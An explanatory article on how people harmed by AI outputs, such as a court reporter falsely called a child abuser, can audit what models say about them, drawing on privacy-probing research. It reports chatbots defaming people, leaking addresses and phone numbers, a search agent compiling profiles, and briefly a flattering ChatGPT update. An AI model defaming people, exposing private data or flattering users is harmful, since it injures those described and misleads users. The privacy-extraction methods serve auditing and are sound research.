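# Subject-initiated auditing: how reports from affected people become evidence of AI harm

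## What a subject-initiated audit is and why it is needed

A subject-initiated audit is a test of an AI model that starts with a person the model has affected, such as someone it falsely describes as a criminal or whose home address it gives to strangers. That person, or somebody acting on their report, checks what the model produces, works out whether it is wrong or harmful, and takes the finding to whoever can change that output. "Subject-initiated audit" is not an established term. Researchers write about self-audits, user-driven audits and individual reporting, which overlap but differ.

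An early, well-documented case is that of Martin Bernklau, a journalist in Tübingen, Germany, who had covered trials at the district court for decades. In August 2024 he typed his name and town into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to see how his articles were being received online. A German television report, which the video-translation company alugha published in English transcript, quotes some of the answers. One described a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau charged with abusing children and wards. Others called him an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a swindler of widows. Copilot had confused him with defendants in trials he had written about, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. It also gave his real address and telephone number, with directions to his house.

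Bernklau filed a criminal complaint. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that the Tübingen prosecutors rejected it because no human had written the accusations. A data-protection official then contacted Microsoft, and the accusations disappeared but returned three days later. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Microsoft Copilot Falsely Accuses Journalist Martin Bernklau of Crimes*, dated 16 August 2024. In the Deutsche Welle report *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, Ibrahim (2026) adds that Bernklau's attempt at legal action initially failed.

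The 2024 version of Copilot has been replaced, and newer models make things up less often, but they still do it. The newer cases below come from products that hundreds of millions of people use.

### Four kinds of harm to one person

A person-specific harm is one tied to a single identifiable person. Such harms come in four kinds:

- False statements: Copilot's answer that Bernklau had abused children.
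- Disclosure of true private facts: the same chatbot's directions to his front door.
- Fake images: an image generator turns a teacher's staff photograph into a nude picture.
- Worse treatment in a decision: a bank's model refuses a loan to a Black applicant whose finances would have got a white applicant accepted.

One incident can involve more than one kind, as Bernklau's did, and the remedies differ. Correcting the false claims that he had been convicted would not have dealt with the telephone number.

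### The subject is often not the user

The subject is the real person an output or decision is about, and the user is whoever operates the system. Bernklau was both, which made his case unusually easy to discover.

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, the chatbot produced a fictitious summary that accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzlement. Walters was the subject of the summary but had no part in the conversation. He sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in May 2025, as *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) explains.

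The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac also learned from somebody else about the crimes attributed to him. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation confronted him with a Google AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results, and cancelled his concert. According to a lawsuit he has since filed, the summary described him as a convicted sex offender. The Canadian broadcaster CKOM reported the details, and no court has yet tested his claims. *Ashley MacIsaac Files Lawsuit Against Google For AI Overview Inaccuracy* (Stoddard, 2026) quotes the apology in which the First Nation admitted that it had relied on "incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search".

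In both cases the subject could have refuted the output at once but could not see it, and the user who could see it had no particular reason to doubt it. MacIsaac found out because the organisers told him why they were cancelling. A job applicant would not find out if the employer hired someone else without explaining why.

Much of the literature on auditing by ordinary people focuses on users. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) concentrates on harms that users can recognise and report themselves. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) allows for a wider "affected population", which may include users' loved ones. But the reporting system it sketches for ChatGPT covers only users, so Walters would not have been eligible to report.

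### How a model comes to make a claim about a person

A language model learns from a large amount of text which words tend to follow which. When somebody asks it about a named person, its answer can arise in four ways, and a single answer may combine them.

A model can reproduce facts about a person from its training data, and it often does for well-known people. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) points out that a random guess at a full date of birth has less than one chance in 35,000 of being right, so a correct answer suggests that the date was in the training data.

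Other errors come from web search. Many chatbots search the web first and write their answer from the results, which prevents some errors but introduces new ones. MacIsaac has said that the claims about him came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. A chatbot may also link to sources that don't contain its claim. According to Techdirt, a Munich court found in 2026 that Google's AI Overview had confused two publishers with other, disreputable firms and had drawn connections that none of the linked sources contained.

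A model can also infer facts from the name itself. Staufer and colleagues built a tool that lets people check what a model associates with their name, and 303 residents of EU countries tried it on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Although the participants were not famous, the model's answers were correct 94.4% of the time for sex or gender and 74.3% of the time for eye colour. Accuracy across all features was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, compared with 28.4% for those who did not. The model seems to have relied more on guessing from what a name suggests than on stored knowledge of individuals.

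The remaining source is invention, which the field calls hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model three times for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

They also have a mathematical account of why this happens. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half plausible errors, and the task of sorting one from the other. Any language model can serve as the sorter: count a statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that a model which sorts badly must also generate badly:

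err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, and err_iiv is its error rate at sorting valid statements from errors ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors, and δ measures miscalibration, which tends to be small after the first stage of training. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is also small. If the birthday isn't in the training data, no pattern in that data helps the model identify it. Sorting is then close to random guessing, so err_iiv approaches one half and the bound approaches an error rate of 100%.

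If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Most facts about private people appear in that data once or never.

A model could avoid the bound by answering "I don't know", and later training can teach it to. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to their paper, reports that GPT-5 hallucinates much less often than earlier models, but still does.

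*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes something similar inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but a "known entity" signal turns that default off when a familiar name comes up. When researchers turned the signal on by hand for an unknown "Michael Batkin", the model answered that he played chess. The same error can occur naturally when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The name of a reporter with hundreds of bylines seems likely to cause this error, though that is conjecture because the experiment was on a different company's model.

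In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, attributed Copilot's claims about Bernklau to its training data. He said the model had learned to associate Bernklau's name with words for abuse and fraud because they appeared together in article after article. This is plausible, but Copilot also drew on Bing search results, and The Decoder found that it cited YouTube videos of the Nuremberg trials and of a footballer singing the national anthem. Nobody outside Microsoft could determine where the claims came from. As Staufer and colleagues stress, the output alone does not reveal whether a model memorised a claim, inferred it, pieced it together or fell back on what is common in the population.

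### Why tests before release miss these harms

Developers test their models extensively before release, and the tests do reduce errors. For harms to single people they have some built-in blind spots.

Because a benchmark score is an average, a model that describes 9,999 people in 10,000 correctly scores 99.99%, even if it falsely calls the remaining person a child abuser. Averages over demographic groups have the same problem on a smaller scale, and Cha similarly objects that broad categories hide differences among the people inside them. Cha also notes that most audits use simulated conversations and no memory of earlier ones, whereas deployed assistants adapt to the user. Two people who ask about the same subject may therefore get different answers.

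The deeper problem is that a tester needs ground truth, the correct value of a fact, to check the output against. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) avoids this need by asking models about 62,411 names of things that do not exist, such as invented diseases, conferences and elections. Any information in the answer is a hallucination by definition. Across six widely used open models, 16.2% of answers were wrong when the models were asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4% when they were asked what it meant. Frontier models also failed, especially on questions that assumed the thing existed. A question like "What was he convicted of?", which assumes a conviction, may well cause the same failure, but the benchmark does not test this because it contains no people. Jung and Gonen removed the person entries from one source dataset, and the other sources supply technical terms and events.

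The trick would not work for real people in any case. Much of what a model might write about Bernklau, for example, is true. To identify what is false, a developer would need a file on his criminal record, health, family and address, and similar files on everybody else. Compiling those files would be a worse invasion of privacy than most of the errors they helped catch.

The subject already has that file. Kalai and colleagues could mark three birthdays wrong because the model had been asked about one of them. Their opening example is therefore a small self-audit, in which a subject questions a model about themselves. The tool that Staufer and colleagues built also depends on the subject's knowledge, since its users supply the true values.

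Dai and colleagues add that people outside the company find problems nobody thought to test for. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT dangerously flattering, users complained in public, and OpenAI withdrew the update in about a week. Public complaints work for faults that everyone can see and joke about. But very few people see a false claim that one person in Tübingen was convicted of a crime, and only that person can be sure it is false.

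Relying on subjects makes injured people do unpaid work for the company that injured them, and it begins only after the harm. Cha warns that such burdens fall hardest on people in minority groups. These are good reasons to make reporting easy and to keep testing before release, but the missing ground truth still has to come from subjects.

### From complaint to repair

A complete subject-initiated audit would go through these stages:

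1. The subject learns of an output or decision and keeps a record of it.
2. The subject, or a helper, questions the model systematically to see what it produces and how often.
3. Somebody independent verifies the report.
4. The tester runs the same questions on similar people, to see whether the subject fares worse.
5. A database or a standing reporting system gathers the report with others about the same model.
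6. Analysts check whether the reports add up to a pattern.
7. The developer meets whatever legal duties the report has triggered.
8. The developer repairs the fault, and somebody checks that the repair has held.

Few real cases follow the whole path. Bernklau's went almost straight from complaint to repair, and the repair failed within days. By September 2024 Copilot was describing him as the victim of a false accusation, but it is unclear whether a repair or publicity caused the improvement. Thorne credited an automatic reply that Microsoft had installed. The Decoder's writer, who got a similar answer, traced it to press coverage of the case, which the rival chatbot Perplexity was also repeating.

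Here, a report is a subject's account of one harmful output or decision, with any accompanying evidence. How much a single report proves depends on the kind of harm. A report of a false accusation can establish that the system produced a falsehood about the subject on a particular date, if it includes a reliable record of the output and proof of the truth. The subject is injured whether or not anyone else has suffered the same harm. Disclosure of personal information is harder to prove because a correct detail may be a guess, which is unlikely for a telephone number but plausible for an eye colour. A fake image is itself evidence of harm, but it may not show which system made it. A single refused loan proves almost nothing about discrimination, because the applicant cannot see how the model treated others.

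No single report shows how often a fault occurs or what causes it. Dai and colleagues write that "one person having one bad experience" does not necessarily imply a problem with the system. Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, Staufer and colleagues want evidence that a result holds across differently worded prompts, along with baselines, timestamps and model versions. Bernklau's experience shows why timestamps matter, since a test on the second quiet day would have found nothing wrong.

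### An invented example

Ines Tarrow is an invented court reporter, and the details of her case, including all the numbers given later, are also invented. She has covered criminal trials for a regional newspaper for fifteen years and has never faced a charge. A neighbour asks a popular chatbot who she is. The answer includes the correct newspaper but also a false claim that a court convicted her of embezzlement in 2019. Tarrow had reported on an embezzlement trial that year, in which the defendant was a local treasurer.

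The neighbour is the user and Tarrow is the subject. The neighbour sends her a screenshot that shows the answer but not the question, the date or the model version. Tarrow can prove that she has no criminal record. She does not know whether the chatbot would give the same answer tomorrow or to anyone else, or whether it makes similar errors about other court reporters. She has not yet asked it anything herself.

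## How a person can test what a model says about them

Ines Tarrow can begin by asking the chatbot who she is. Bernklau found the claims about himself in much the same way. But a single answer is a poor measurement, because a different wording can change it and even a correct answer may be a guess.

Since 2023, researchers have built tools that make self-audits more systematic. The tools send a model short prompts, called probes, to test whether it links a name to a given fact. They ask for the same fact in several ways and compare the answers with what the model produces about someone else, or about no one in particular.

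### Prompts built from the subject's own data

Kim, Yun and colleagues proposed the basic method in *ProPILE* (2023). Subjects list facts about themselves, such as their email address, phone number and home address. They put all but one into an unfinished sentence and check whether the model supplies the missing one. For example, a probe for a fictional Jane Doe gives her email address and ends with "Her phone number is".

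A phone number in a random piece of text does little harm, because nothing connects it to its owner. Kim and colleagues therefore define a leak by comparison:

Pr(aₘ | A∖ₘ) > Pr(aₘ)

Here aₘ is the missing fact and A∖ₘ is the list of the person's other facts. The model exposes a link if it assigns the missing fact a higher probability when given those other facts than when given no context. The experiments compared the missing fact with the same kind of fact about a randomly chosen person.

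Researchers tested OPT-1.3B, a small open model. Its training data is public, so they could use real people's details that they knew the model had been trained on. On average, the model assigned higher probabilities to a person's true phone number, email address, home address and family relationships than to somebody else's. The difference for universities was not statistically significant.

With five differently worded prompts, the model reproduced a phone number exactly at a rate of 0.0047%, or about one in 21,000. When Kim and colleagues used the model's internals to tune a prompt, the rate rose above 1%. Developers can tune prompts this way but the public can't, so a subject who fails to extract her phone number has not shown that the model will never produce it. Even a 0.01% chance per attempt would lead to about ten disclosures if 10,000 people each tried ten times.

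The method requires people to give their details to the very company they are worried about. A stalker who has someone's email address could also abuse it to look for that person's phone number. Kim and colleagues suggest that such a tool accept only details from the user's verified profile.

### Ranking the truth against false values

A match means little if the model gives the same answer about everyone. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tackled this problem with WikiMem, a collection of sentence templates for 243 kinds of fact about people, including occupation, spouse and criminal convictions. The method fills each template with the true value and with 100 false ones from other people's entries in Wikidata, a public database. It then measures how surprising each sentence is to the model:

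NLL(h, v) = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

NLL stands for negative log-likelihood, h is the person, and v is the value. Each p is the probability the model assigns to a word given the words before it, so a sentence full of improbable words has a high NLL.

Some values are unsurprising for anybody, and some fit the sound or origin of a name. Staufer corrects for both:

s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α · mean[NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h̃, v)]

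Here h₀ is the phrase "this person", and h̃ is a garbled version of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for Jane Doe. The first bracket measures how much less surprising the value becomes when the real name replaces "this person". The second subtracts the effect of using a garbled name instead. If a true value gets the highest score, Staufer counts the fact as memorised.

Some invented numbers for Tarrow show how this works. The first three columns give the surprise of each sentence:

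| Occupation | "This person" | Similar names | Ines Tarrow | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| journalist | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| treasurer | 9.0 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 2.2 |

"Journalist" is less surprising for Tarrow than "treasurer", so it is the likelier answer. But "treasurer" scores higher because her name in particular makes that word much less surprising. The score detects words linked to a name, which may not be the words the model would normally answer with.

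Staufer sets α to 1. The "this person" terms then cancel, so the score is the surprise for similar names minus the surprise for the real name.

Staufer tried the method on open models with 200 people from Wikidata, half of them well known, and five basic facts about each. When a fact counted as memorised only if the results were consistent across 11 wordings, Llama 3.1 8B had memorised 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known ones. When one successful wording was enough, the rate for the well-known group rose above 80%. A person who tries a single wording and gets nothing therefore has very little evidence that the model hasn't memorised the fact.

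It is less clear how much context a subject should give. In the ProPILE experiments, adding a phone number to the name produced about five times as many correct email addresses. In Staufer's experiments, adding true facts about the person lowered the scores on every model, perhaps because the facts made more endings plausible. It seems sensible to try the name both alone and with some context.

### One LMP2 query, step by step

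WikiMem needs the probability of a sentence that the tester supplies, but commercial chat models provide, at best, the probabilities of text they generate themselves. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, worked around this by giving the model a sentence with a broken last word and telling it to repair that word. Their tool, LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe), is the one that 303 EU residents tried on GPT-4o.

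If Tarrow used it to test her occupation, the query would run like this:

1. She enters her full name, chooses "occupation" from a list of 50 features and types the true value, "journalist". (In the study, each participant chose three features.)
2. The tool cuts "journalist" down to its first two characters, "jo". It also generates 20 random two-letter alternatives, such as "te" and "wu".
3. It puts each of the 21 beginnings into up to five differently worded sentences. One probe reads "Ines Tarrow's occupation is jo" and another "Ines Tarrow's occupation is te". Five wordings make 105 probes.
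4. The model returns only the corrected last word. It might turn "te" into "teacher". Hardly any occupation begins with "wu", so there the model has to fall back on something else, and a strong link between Tarrow and journalism could show itself.
5. The tool compares the results with those for "this person", to reduce the influence of answers that the model would give about anyone.
6. It pools the answers and displays up to five of them, with two measures.

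The first measure, association strength, shows how the evidence divides among the answers. For each answer, LMP2 combines how often the model produced it with the average probability the model gave it, with more weight on frequency. It keeps the 20 strongest answers, drops the weak ones and rescales the rest to add up to 100%. LMP2 could not get probabilities from some models, including GPT-5. For these, each answer counts as one vote, unless the same probe about "this person" produced the same answer.

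The second measure, confidence, shows how strongly the evidence concentrates on one answer. LMP2 uses the larger of two numbers, the leading answer's share of the total strength among the top 20 and a separate measure of how lopsided the distribution is. If "journalist" held 60% of the strength, "lawyer" 25% and "teacher" 15%, confidence would be at least 60%. If confidence is below 15%, the tool reports that it found no meaningful associations.

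"Confidence" here describes how much the model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are true. Many models repeatedly answered "ambidextrous" when the missing word was the hand a person writes with, and "+1" when it was a phone number. The mismatch was worst for the websites where people have accounts, with average confidence of about 0.57 but only about 2% of answers correct.

Somebody in Tarrow's position is looking for confident wrong answers, so finding one is a result, not a defect of the measurement. If the model links her name to embezzlement in nearly every wording of the question, other users are likely to see the claim too.

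### Validation on famous and invented names

Staufer and Morehouse tested LMP2 on 100 famous people and 100 invented people, whose names they made by combining common first names and surnames. If LMP2 works, it should find stronger links for the famous people, and it did on all eight models, though the gap was narrow for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B. Ministral 8B, a small open model, showed almost no confidence in any answer about the invented people, as a cautious model should.

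They then measured how accurate the answers about famous people were. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true values that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose someone has had four employers and the model names two companies, one of them correctly. Precision is then 1/2, recall is 1/4 and F1 is 1/3, where 1 is a perfect score.

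Grok-3 did best with an average of 0.54, followed by GPT-5 with 0.47. Among the small open models, Qwen3 4B scored 0.19 and Ministral 8B 0.16. The scoring was somewhat harsh. GPT-5 lost credit for placing the home of the artist Hokusai in Japan when the expected answer was Uraga, a district of a Japanese city, and for answering "doctorate" where the database had "Doctor of Philosophy".

The test shows that LMP2 can distinguish a name with a large public record from a name with none. Most people who want a self-audit fall in between. When the 303 EU residents used the tool, GPT-4o's confidence also fell in between, with one cluster of high values and another of low ones. The validation supports the method in general, but it can't show that a particular answer about a private person is correct.

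### What ordinary people found

Before the 303 residents tried the tool, Staufer and Morehouse surveyed 155 others about it. Of these, 60% wanted to use it and another 20% thought they might. Fewer than 5% believed that language models could not answer personal questions about them. The features that worried respondents most were their phone number, home and medical conditions.

In the trial itself, GPT-4o's top answer was right 45% of the time. It reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 of the 50 features. A selection of the results shows how uneven they were:

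| Feature | People who tested it | Correct | Said the fact was online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Citizenship | 28 | 62% | 62% |
| Home | 24 | 29% | 58% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Height | 47 | 0% | 19% |

The figure of 11 features overstates how much the model knows about people. One of the 11 is the number of people the participant has killed, which GPT-4o got right for seven of the eight who tested it, presumably by answering zero. Another is awards received, which only three people tested. Most of the others are traits that are common or easy to infer from a name. When a correct answer required a record of the person, the model usually failed. Most participants said that their occupation could be found online, but GPT-4o named it correctly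 for only two of them.

Participants judged 87% of the model's answers not to be privacy violations and 4% to be violations, and were unsure about the rest. But fewer than 3% of participants chose to test their phone number or a medical condition, so these judgments mostly concern things like hair colour. They are weak evidence of how people would react if an answer falsely described them as convicted of a crime.

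Even so, 72% wanted popular models to erase or correct the personal data they generate. Some participants felt the data belonged to them, and others feared misuse or errors. People may not care that a model has guessed their hair colour but still want some control over what it produces about them.

### Memorised, inferred or guessed

Most of the LMP2 results for ordinary people suggest that a correct answer does not prove the model has memorised a record of the person.

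Dates of birth are a good test because they are so hard to guess. For famous people, at least 83% of GPT-4o's answers were right, which is very hard to explain without memorisation. For ordinary participants, it got only two right. The effect of names also suggests that GPT-4o was inferring details about ordinary participants rather than retrieving them. It was far more accurate for people who thought their name revealed their background, but accuracy differed little between rare names (45.6%) and common ones (50.0%). If the model had been retrieving records, it should have been more accurate for rare names, since fewer people share them.

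Staufer and Morehouse have two pieces of evidence that guessing does not fully explain the models' accuracy. Accuracy was 60.8% for facts that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% for other facts. That gap is suggestive, but gender probably accounts for some of it, because it is often online and also easy to infer. Their other evidence is that accuracy stayed fairly high for less common traits such as blue eyes, which a model that always answered "brown" would have got wrong every time.

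The probes are a weakness in the blue-eyes result. LMP2 includes the first two letters of the true answer, and its random alternatives always contain a vowel. "Blue", "brown" and "green" all begin with two consonants, so a blue-eyed participant's probes would have included "bl" but never "br" or "gr". The comparison with the neutral subject "this person" should remove some of the advantage this gives "blue", because the tool sends the same letters for both. Repeating the test without the true letters would show how much is left.

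Cues in the prompt can matter a great deal. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, examined how often models reproduce email addresses and phone numbers from their training data, in 32 languages. They measured how much of each answer the prompt had already given away:

c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

The ratio divides the length of the longest run of characters that the prompt p shares with the target s by the length of s. If a prompt mentions Jane Doe and her email address begins "janedoe@", the prompt has supplied everything before the @ sign.

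In one test, they gave the model the text that came just before an email address or phone number in the training data. The largest model completed 527 email addresses correctly, about 1% of those tested. The average overlap was 0.90 for these successes and 0.50 for the failures. Among prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two.

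Another test gave the model little more than the person's name. About 80% of the email addresses it got right were at Gmail or similar public providers, and most followed an obvious pattern such as first name, dot, surname. When the cues were strong enough, the models could also reconstruct addresses that were not in their training data, so they cannot have memorised them.

These findings cast doubt on many claims of leakage, but they come from three older models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Bigger models generally retain more, as the dates of birth of famous people show. The overlap test filters out easy cases such as "janedoe@gmail.com", but it can't show whether a model recalled or guessed the address, because the model may have memorised it and also be able to guess it.

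WikiMem's comparison with similar names partly controls for what a name suggests, because similar names carry many of the same cues. LMP2 keeps only the comparison with "this person", so whatever a name suggests stays in the result. This may be why the two methods give such different results for gender. LMP2 found gender the easiest feature of all, whereas Staufer's WikiMem test rarely counted it as memorised, and almost never did in the version of Llama tuned to follow instructions. Staufer suspects that safety training caused the drop in the tuned version, but subtracting what a first name reveals would also lower the score.

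Whether the model memorised a claim or made it up matters only for some purposes. If Tarrow wants to show that a chatbot falsely calls her an embezzler, it makes no difference. If she wants to show that her data was used in training, a correct answer about her gender or native language does not prove it, because the model could have guessed either from her name. An obscure fact would be much better evidence, provided that her name does not suggest it and the prompt contains no part of it.

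### Newer models and web search

Newer versions have replaced GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the other models in these studies, so the accuracy figures apply only to those older models. The methods work on any model that accepts text, but each new model needs testing again.

A newer website, In the Weights, lets anyone run a quick version of the test. According to The Decoder's *Website "In the Weights" shows whether AI models know who you are*, two former OpenAI employees, Joey Flynn and Thomas Dimson, built it. The site asks several models about a name without letting them search the web, then combines the answers into a strength score. The maximum is 996, for names like Mozart and Taylor Swift, and two of The Decoder's journalists scored 175 and 262. beSpacific's *Are You In the Weights* lists GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 among the models, all more recent than any in the LMP2 study. It also lists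 a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, which recognises far fewer people.

The site's approach is much simpler than LMP2's. poweredbyai.app's *In the Weights is your new AI centric vanity search* reports that the site asks each model a question like "Who is this person?", requests up to ten descriptions and groups the similar ones. An advantage of this open question is that it gives the model only the name. But the site has no correct answers to compare the descriptions with, and its makers warn that models may invent biographical details and that common names often give worse results. A high score means that models recognise the name, but their descriptions of the person could still be wrong.

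All of these tools test what a model produces from its training alone, and web search can change the result completely. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, gave several systems the names and affiliations of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and checked by hand every fact that came back. They tried GPT-4o in several settings:

| Setting | Facts per person | Correct |
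|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 3.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 7.6 | 71% |
| GPT-4o in a purpose-built search agent | 70.3 | 92% |
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% |

The agent, IcebergExplorer, repeatedly searches for the person, discards irrelevant results, extracts facts and images from the remaining pages, and uses what it has learned to write new searches. It adds, updates or deletes entries in a profile as it works. With GPT-4o this took about five minutes per person, compared with 18 minutes for the human experts. The model refused in 30% of runs.

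Computer scientists have unusually complete public records, so Chen and colleagues describe this as a worst case. For most people the agent would find less, and it might make more mistakes. Even for computer scientists, an accuracy of 92% on 70 facts leaves five or six per person that are false or that the checkers could not clearly tie to the person. A reader of the profile could not easily pick them out.

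A self-audit has to match the way other people use the product. A test without search can miss both the facts and the mix-ups that search brings in. Turning search on makes the results harder to interpret, because the same question may produce a different answer when the search results change. Staufer and colleagues add that, for common names, extra context such as a home town helps the model find the right person but can also steer the answer towards a stereotype.

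None of these tools quite fits Tarrow's problem. LMP2 includes criminal convictions as a feature, but it needs a true value to compare with the model's answers, and Tarrow has no convictions to enter. Only three people in the trial tested that feature. She is better off questioning the chatbot directly and taking the same precautions as these tools. She should try several wordings, with search on and with search off, and leave the accusation out of the question. For example, she could ask "Who is Ines Tarrow?" rather than "What was Ines Tarrow convicted of?", which assumes a conviction.

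One evening she tries this and saves every answer with the date, the exact question and the settings. Most describe her correctly as a reporter or say the chatbot has no information about her. One, generated with search switched off, repeats the claim that a court convicted her of embezzlement in 2019.

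## How to verify a single report

Tarrow now has two false accusations on file: the neighbour's screenshot and an answer she got herself. She takes both to a consumer group that has no stake in the outcome. Before the group supports her complaint, it needs to answer four questions:

- Did the model produce this output?
- Is the output about this person?
- Is it false, or harmful in some other way?
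- Will it happen again?

Each question needs its own evidence. A real output can be about somebody else with the same name. A report can be valid even if the damaging falsehood never appears again, because the subject has still been harmed if anyone read it.

### What a usable record contains

The best time to collect evidence is while the answer is still on the screen. A usable record contains:

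- the full conversation from the first message, with any files the user uploaded
- the date and time
- the model, its version and the product through which the user reached it
- the settings, including any standing instructions the user has given the chatbot
- whether memory (the product's store of facts from earlier conversations) was on, and what it held
- whether web search was on, and copies of any sources the answer displayed
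- the number of attempts, including those that produced nothing harmful

The number of attempts is easy to overlook, but without it nobody can tell one bad answer in three attempts from one in 300. Staufer and colleagues recommend that audit tools export it too.

Few reporting forms ask for all this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff at AI developers. The developers needed to know the model, its version, how it was accessed and the location, which determines which laws apply. Most of the forms collected only the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

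Missing dates also cause problems in court. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026), the judge could not tell what false information, if any, Google's AI had produced about the plaintiff during a gap of more than a year.

Sexual images of children are an exception to the advice to save everything. Longpre and colleagues warn that possessing or submitting such images as evidence may be illegal, even if they are synthetic. Their form therefore does not accept the material and directs the person to the proper authorities. The exception matters for pupils whose classmates have made fake nude pictures of them.

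### Screenshots, shared links and provider logs

Three kinds of evidence can show that a chatbot produced an answer:

| Evidence | What it adds | How it can mislead | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | How the answer looked on the screen | Anyone can edit a web page's text in a browser before capturing it, or crop out the question | The owner deletes it, or an app strips the file's date |
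| Shared link | A copy of the conversation on the provider's own site | The user may have steered the model through memory or standing instructions that the page omits | The user or the provider removes the page |
| Provider log | The exact prompt, time, version and settings | The provider controls it and may disclose only part of it | The provider deletes old logs, or the user closes the account |

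A log is usually the best evidence, but the subject may have no way to get it. The conversation about Tarrow is still in the neighbour's account, and the company has good reason not to show her another customer's chats. The neighbour shares a link, which shows that the conversation began with the question "Who is Ines Tarrow?", and confirms that memory and search were off. The group asks the neighbour not to delete anything and to request that the company preserve its log. The group keeps the link private because anyone who opens it will read the accusation.

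Search summaries are harder to document, because there is no conversation to share and the next search may produce a different summary. The author James Keene is suing Google over several of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his exhibits appear to be screenshots. His complaint also alleges that several people, whom it names, saw the same or similar results, and that Google privately apologised for the error. If those allegations are true, the screenshots need much less technical proof.

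MacIsaac has described similar evidence. The concert organisers showed him that other people had seen the summary, and the Lethbridge Herald (2025) reported him saying that Google had apologised. He ended his lawsuit in July 2026 (Powless, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, 2026), so that case will not establish exactly what the summary contained.

### When the question supplies the accusation

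A genuine output can still mislead if the user's prompt suggested the harmful claim. A chatbot told to write a news story about Tarrow's embezzlement conviction may comply, and a cropped screenshot of the story would look like an accusation. A question such as "Why did Ines Tarrow go to prison?" has a similar but weaker effect. The suggestion can also come from an earlier message or the product's memory, so the record has to include both.

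One way to test for this is to change the crime. If the model confirms an arson conviction as readily as one for embezzlement, it is probably taking the crime from the question. If it confirms only embezzlement, or mentions embezzlement in answer to a neutral question, it probably links Tarrow's name to that crime in particular.

Harm from leading questions still counts, since real users ask them. In the Munich case, people searched for a publisher's name followed by the word "scam", and Google's AI Overview answered "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. According to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*, Google's own autocomplete had suggested the word, so a customer with no suspicions could easily have sent the same search. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google disputes the ruling.

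A verifier should therefore count neutral and leading questions separately and record where the leading words came from.

### Whether the output is about this person

In 2023 Bing confused Jeffery Battle, a technologist, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. Its statement about a prison term was true only of the convicted man. To decide which of two people an answer is about, a verifier can check its other details, such as an employer, a town or a photograph. The neighbour's answer named Tarrow's newspaper, so a reader would take it to be about her, even if the conviction was someone else's.

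An answer with no such details is harder to judge. If another Ines Tarrow really had been convicted of embezzlement, the sentence "Ines Tarrow was convicted of embezzlement" could be a correct statement about her. The reporter could still lose a job over it, but the complaint would then be that the chatbot failed to distinguish between two people.

The group also needs to know that the woman complaining is the Ines Tarrow described in the output. Otherwise a stranger could pose as her and learn from the investigation whether she has a criminal record. But a person complaining about privacy shouldn't have to hand over a lot of private documents. Tarrow can write from the email address that her newspaper publishes for her. She can show the group an official certificate that she has no convictions, and the group can note its date and issuer without keeping a copy.

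If a chatbot has disclosed someone's telephone number, the verifier can call it and see who answers. Storing the number as a scrambled "hash" offers little protection, because a computer can scramble every possible number and look for the match. For a similar reason, LMP2 collects little and keeps the true values in the user's browser, though the model's provider still receives the name and the first two characters of each value.

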